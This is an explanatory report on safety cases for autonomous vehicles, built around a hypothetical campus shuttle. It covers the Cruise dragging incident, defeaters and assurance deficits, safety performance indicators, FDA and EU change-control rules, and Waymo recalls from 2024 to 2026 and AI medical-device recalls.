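| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | The software registers a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop |
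| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 6 metres |

Nothing in the taxi had broken. Its software chose a response based on where the impact occurred, and would have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person. It located the impact from the object's position just before contact. By then the woman was so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect little more than a raised leg at the side. The software therefore recorded a side impact, for which the planned response was to pull over in the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but a map error prevented the software from recognising this.

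The industry calls such a planned end state a minimal risk condition. Koopman objects to the name because the state is only a stable stop and may not have the lowest risk. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car stopped in the road may block a fire engine. Cruise had faced public criticism for taxis that blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design.

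The choice between staying put and moving depended on a classification that the software could get wrong, so the designers needed to compare the consequences of each mistake. A taxi that stays put after a side impact blocks a lane for some minutes, while one that moves after a frontal impact may drag someone. Staying put has the milder worst case, so it should be the default until someone has checked for people under the car. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

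The sources differ on whether the taxi could have avoided hitting her. Exponent states in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable. Koopman, citing a calculation in the body of the same analysis, argues that the taxi could have stopped if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Stopping in that distance from 30 km/h, with a quarter-second delay, would have required braking at about 7.5 m/s², which is forceful but possible on a dry road. The dragging was easier to prevent, since the taxi only had to stay where it was.

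### What a human supervisor can prevent

The remote staff connected within five seconds, which is quick for a person, but the taxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, so they were too late to stop it. Their video was also slightly delayed. A bystander called the emergency services. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise did, although the staff knew that a pedestrian had been hurt.

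A remote operator would not stop the shuttle any faster. If the video was two seconds old and the operator took 1.5 seconds to react, the shuttle would travel 19 metres at 20 km/h before it began to brake. Adelard also considers human approval of each decision unsuitable for systems that must decide quickly, and expects people supervising highly autonomous systems to mostly review what has already happened.

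Someone on board could react sooner. Koopman argues that a safety driver could have prevented the dragging in San Francisco and perhaps the collision. But the operator in Tempe was behind the wheel and failed to brake because she was not watching the road. False alarms could make inattention worse. A person responsible for ten shuttles with the monitor described above would receive 36 false alarms an hour, or about 7,200 for each real alarm.

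The shuttle's developer should therefore leave emergency braking to the vehicle and give the operator decisions that can wait, such as whether the shuttle may move again after a collision. It should stay locked in place until the operator has a current view of the ground around and beneath it, even if traffic builds up behind.

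## Combining the evidence in a safety case and keeping it current

Keeping the shuttle locked after a collision deals with one hazard, but an assessor has to judge the whole vehicle. The developer therefore needs an argument that connects each measure to the test results, the rules and the team's working methods.

### One claim and four branches

The shuttle's top claim could be that software version 12 carries passengers on the mapped campus route, in daylight and without snow, at an acceptable risk to them and to people nearby. The version and the conditions belong in the claim because evidence from another version or another campus may not support it.

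| Branch | Claim | Evidence it needs | Effect of a weakness on other branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output variation | A replayed recording gives the same detections and braking commands | Repeated runs, and a list of the inputs, state and version held fixed | A single passed test counts for less everywhere |
| Heuristics | Each rule's assumptions hold on the route, or the shuttle notices in time that they do not | The list of assumptions, a check of all rule combinations, video of the campus | A gap becomes a new hazard |
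| Practice | Leakage or poor labels do not explain the good test results | The data log, recordings that the developers never used | The miss rate used for the hazards is too low |
| Hazards | A limit, monitor or backup keeps the risk of each listed hazard acceptable | The control diagram, fault trees, tests of the backup | Each new measure brings its own assumptions and hazards |

Suppose an engineer discovers that parked vans on the route can hide a child for longer than the half-second rule keeps a track, and the team adds this hazard to the list. Lidar cannot detect a child behind a van either, so the lidar guard may not cover the hazard as the team expects. If the child steps out 5 metres ahead while the vehicle is travelling at 20 km/h, the guard will brake too late to stop in time.

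The team therefore adds a rule that, beside parked vehicles, limits the shuttle to 10 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in 2.7 metres. The rule works only if the shuttle recognises parked vehicles, so the heuristics branch needs new evidence. The team also has to repeat the simulated test if its result varies between runs, and must use scenarios that the engineers did not use to choose the new speed. The safety case should record these links, because someone who later removes the speed limit to save time may otherwise not know that the child's safety depends on it.

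### How an assessor uses defeaters

A defeater is a stated reason why an argument might be wrong. The assessor writes it next to the step it applies to, and the developer has to answer it with evidence, change the shuttle, weaken the claim or record the doubt as unresolved.

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, describe a method that helps find defeaters by examining confidence separately in an argument's context, evidence and inferences. The table also includes direct counterexamples to the claim.

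| Target | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The team recorded its test images in the summer holiday, when the campus was half empty | New recordings in term time |
| Evidence | Nobody checked the labels on the test images | A second person labels a sample |
| Inference | The detector finds people, but nobody has shown that the shuttle then stops in time | Tests from first detection to standstill |
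| Claim | A passenger fell during a trial stop last week | Gentler braking, or a lower speed |

More evidence of the same kind cannot resolve every defeater. For example, another 10,000 holiday images would not reduce the doubt about term time, and a thousand smooth stops would not change the fact that the passenger fell.

An assessor with limited time should start with the claim that would change the risk most if it were wrong. For the shuttle, this is probably the claim that the camera and the lidar rarely miss the same person, because even a small share of common-cause failures can put the risk above its limit.

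Answering one defeater often raises another, so the process needs a stopping point. Burton and Herd call the remaining doubts assurance deficits. The developer has to show that the team has identified these deficits and that they are too small to cause concern, which takes judgement.

### Can a safety case mislead the people who write it?

Nancy Leveson, whose work underlies STPA, has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, because people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review examined the loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft, which killed 14 people in 2006. It found this attitude among the people responsible for the aircraft's safety case, who had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway after decades of service. Their work overlooked serious dangers.

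Defenders of safety cases can reply that defeaters make looking for faults part of the job. This holds only if someone outside the team writes the defeaters, since developers can easily choose doubts they already know how to answer. Because UL 4600's independent assessor may only audit the paperwork, the shuttle's developer should also pay for a separate technical review by people with no stake in the launch date.

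Another criticism is that a safety case can look complete when it is not. If every claim in a diagram has evidence under it, a reader may not notice that the diagram has no branch for the remote operator. Burton and Herd trace part of this problem to the "semantic gap", the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify. They also warn that an argument's overall claim may be inappropriate or become invalid over time, even if all of its evidence is sound.

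Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, a review of 112 studies, reply that a safety argument for an AI system is credible because it can be revised, rather than because it was once exhaustive. This is reasonable for a rented language model that its provider can alter without notice. It is less convincing for the shuttle's detector, which the team can freeze, and revising the argument later does not help someone the shuttle has already hit. If the team rewrites the argument after every incident, no incident can count against it, so the team should keep each abandoned claim on file, with the date and the event that refuted it.

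Critics also object to putting a number on confidence in the whole argument. Suppose a safety case rests on 40 claims, all of which must be true, and experts are 95 percent confident in each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 percent. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 95 percent. Burton and Herd list several ways of combining such values, including Bayesian inference, and point out that all of them need reliable inputs, while the available inputs are uncertain and subjective.

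The same authors recommend using quantitative evidence within a qualitative argument. A braking distance or a count of missed pedestrians is based on measurements, while a claim such as "95 percent confident that the hazard list is complete" usually is not. Rough numbers can still help show which doubts matter. If the launch decision is the same whether the lidar misses one person in 1,000 or one in 500, the team can spend its time on something else.

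### Indicators for individual claims

Some claims in a safety case will become false after release, as the campus changes or people use the shuttle differently. Lee and colleagues describe proposals to link claims to live measurements, called safety performance indicators. An indicator is most useful if the team decides in advance which claim to re-examine when its value is bad.

| Claim | Indicator | What a bad value reopens |
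|---|---|---|
| The rules do not drop people who are still near the route | Dropped tracks that reappear within two seconds | The half-second rule |
| The shuttle has to brake for a person 0.5 times an hour | Such stops per hour | The limit of 2 × 10⁻⁶ misses per encounter |
| The guard causes at most one false stop in 1,000 hours | Hard stops on an empty road | The guard's settings and the risk of falls |
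| The operator checks the road before releasing the shuttle | Time between seeing the picture and pressing the button | Any credit given to human approval |

Each indicator needs a threshold that allows for chance. If the fleet drives 1,000 hours a month and the claim about false stops is true, the team should expect one false stop a month on average. Four or more would occur by chance in only about 2 percent of months, so four is a sensible threshold for investigating.

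This works only for events that are fairly common. At 1,000 hours a month, the tolerable rate of one missed stop per million hours works out to about one every 83 years, so a year without a collision is almost no evidence for the claim. The team has to watch for precursors, such as people the camera missed but the lidar found.

Logs also omit the most important cases. If both channels fail to detect someone who then jumps out of the way, the shuttle records an empty road. A telephone number on the shuttle's side would let that person report the near miss, and the operator could compare the logs from a sample of trips with video from fixed cameras on the campus.

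### What a retrained detector needs

When an indicator reveals a problem, the team will often want to retrain the detector. After retraining, the team must validate the whole model again, as Adelard advises. Evidence about unchanged parts, such as the measured braking distance, remains valid, but the old detector's failure-free tests do not count towards the estimate of the new version's failure probability.

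As well as comparing averages, an engineer should examine each new miss after a detector is retrained, because retraining can create a hazard even when it reduces the total number of misses. Suppose the old detector missed 20 of 10,000 people in a set of recordings and the new one misses 15, of whom the old one also missed only three. The new version then has 12 new misses, and if most of them are cyclists, the retraining has created a hazard.

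As with evolutionary search, a version that the team chose for its score on these recordings needs a final test on new ones. It could then run on the shuttle for several weeks while the old version still controls the brakes. This would show where the two versions' outputs differ in current traffic, but not how people would react to the new version's braking.

### Change plans in the United States and the European Union

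Regulators have to decide how much of this a company may do without further approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan should describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The company can then make the covered changes without a new marketing application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still require one.

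For example, a plan for software that finds bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version reaches a stated accuracy on scans from hospitals that the developers never used. Searching for tumours would fall outside the plan because it would be a new use. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which follows an earlier final version announced in December 2024.

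The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, covers safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An independent body must assess these functions before sale. The manufacturer must include in its risk assessment how it intends the behaviour to evolve, and the control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. Anyone who later makes a change that the manufacturer did not plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, can become legally responsible as the manufacturer. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027.

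The American plan specifies which changes a company may make and how it must test them. The European rules restrict what the machine may do, however it learns. The American approach suits a model retrained twice a year, because an assessor can check each version against agreed tests. A machine that keeps learning in use has no separate versions to test, so a firm limit on its actions protects people better. The European wording is unclear about whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving.

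The developer can borrow from both sets of rules, although neither is aimed at passenger shuttles. The safety case could list the permitted kinds of retraining with a pass mark for each, and include a speed cap that no retraining can change.

### Waymo's recalls from 2024 to 2026

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, provides the most detailed public evidence of claims that failed after release. When it recalls software, it reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The cars usually stay in service and receive an update.

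The table is based on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) and the later reports *25E-034* (2025), *25E084* (2025), *26E026* (2026) and *26E035* (2026). The information on the two November 2026 recalls comes from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The fourth column gives a claim that any safety case for such a car would need, and the wording is not Waymo's.

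| Filed | Vehicles | Event | Claim it contradicted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole while pulling over | The car avoids fixed objects in its path | Software and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | The car detects barriers and stops for them | Software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped or slowed for school buses, then drove on too soon | The car waits until the bus switches off its signals | Software |
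| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car detected flood water on a fast road and drove on slowly | The car stops for water it cannot cross | Narrower ODD as an interim measure |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | At least 13 entries into freeway construction zones | The car recognises a construction zone and stays out | Software, information on planned closures, more remote assistance |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | The earlier changes keep cars out of closed lanes | No freeway driving; final remedy still in development |
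| November 2026 | 4,488 | A collision after something briefly hid an officer directing traffic | The car keeps following a signal when it loses sight of the officer | Software |

The pole collision required four conditions at once. The map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole, the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", the pole stood in the car's intended path, and no other object nearby caused the car to keep away. A set of tests could cover every pair of these conditions without combining all four.

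The school-bus recall shows why a change to one component can invalidate evidence about another. Waymo's cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of others. The software then classified some cars that had stopped for a bus as blocking it, and they drove on. Because the feature predated the release, a team that retested only the new prediction method could have missed the problem.

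Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had updated the software. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after the update. According to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. This is encouraging, but police do not issue a citation for every incident.

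At least one later incident contradicted a different claim. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the car's priorities could not have prevented this, because the remote assistant made the error.

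Waymo's successive remedies in the freeway recalls were inadequate. After cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco, and Waymo changed the software in June. Eight more closed-lane incidents followed between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, reports that Waymo made another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later.

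California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. Avoiding freeways keeps the cars out of closed freeway lanes even if they cannot recognise them, which none of the software changes was guaranteed to do.

Waymo also says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. This is compatible with the recalls, because a low average crash rate does not show that every group is safe. The people most at risk in the closed-lane incidents were road workers, who make up a tiny share of the people its cars meet, although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. A safety case should therefore contain both the comparison with human drivers and separate claims about groups such as road workers and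 schoolchildren.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

According to MedTech Dive, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, August 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024 and linked 60 of them (6.3 percent) to 182 recall events. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

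The most common cause of recalls was an error in diagnosis or measurement, which contradicts the claim that the device is accurate enough for its patients. The next most common was a delayed or lost function, which contradicts the claim that the device works when a doctor needs it. Depending on the device, an FDA recall can mean a software correction, new instructions or removal from use.

Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, and the study's lead author, Tinglong Dai, said that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. This supports testing with real patients before release, but it does not prove that more trials would have prevented the recalls, because devices with and without trials may differ in other ways, such as their purpose or the size of the company that makes them. An AI device can also be recalled for a reason unrelated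 to its AI, such as a faulty cable.

### What recall counts leave out

Recall counts include only defects that somebody noticed, reported and judged serious enough to recall. The Austin school bus in the January incident, for example, had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arm. In a city whose buses have no cameras, the same behaviour might leave no record. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation in October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

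Recall dates can also be a misleading measure of safety, because a company may fix a problem months before it decides on a recall. Waymo finished installing its remedy for collisions with gates and chains in December 2024 but decided on the recall only in May 2025.

The number of vehicles recalled is also a poor measure of danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a February 2024 recall of 444 cars, while each recall of November 2026 covered 4,488. The increase mostly reflects the growth of the fleet, because a defect in shared software affects every car that runs it.

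Recall records also leave out the hazards that good design prevented. A company that finds a fault in simulation and repairs it before release has no recall to file, but a company that never looks for the fault may also have none if it has been lucky so far. To compare them, an assessor needs the number of relevant encounters, such as stops for school buses, as well as the number of failures. The shuttle's operator should record both from the first day.
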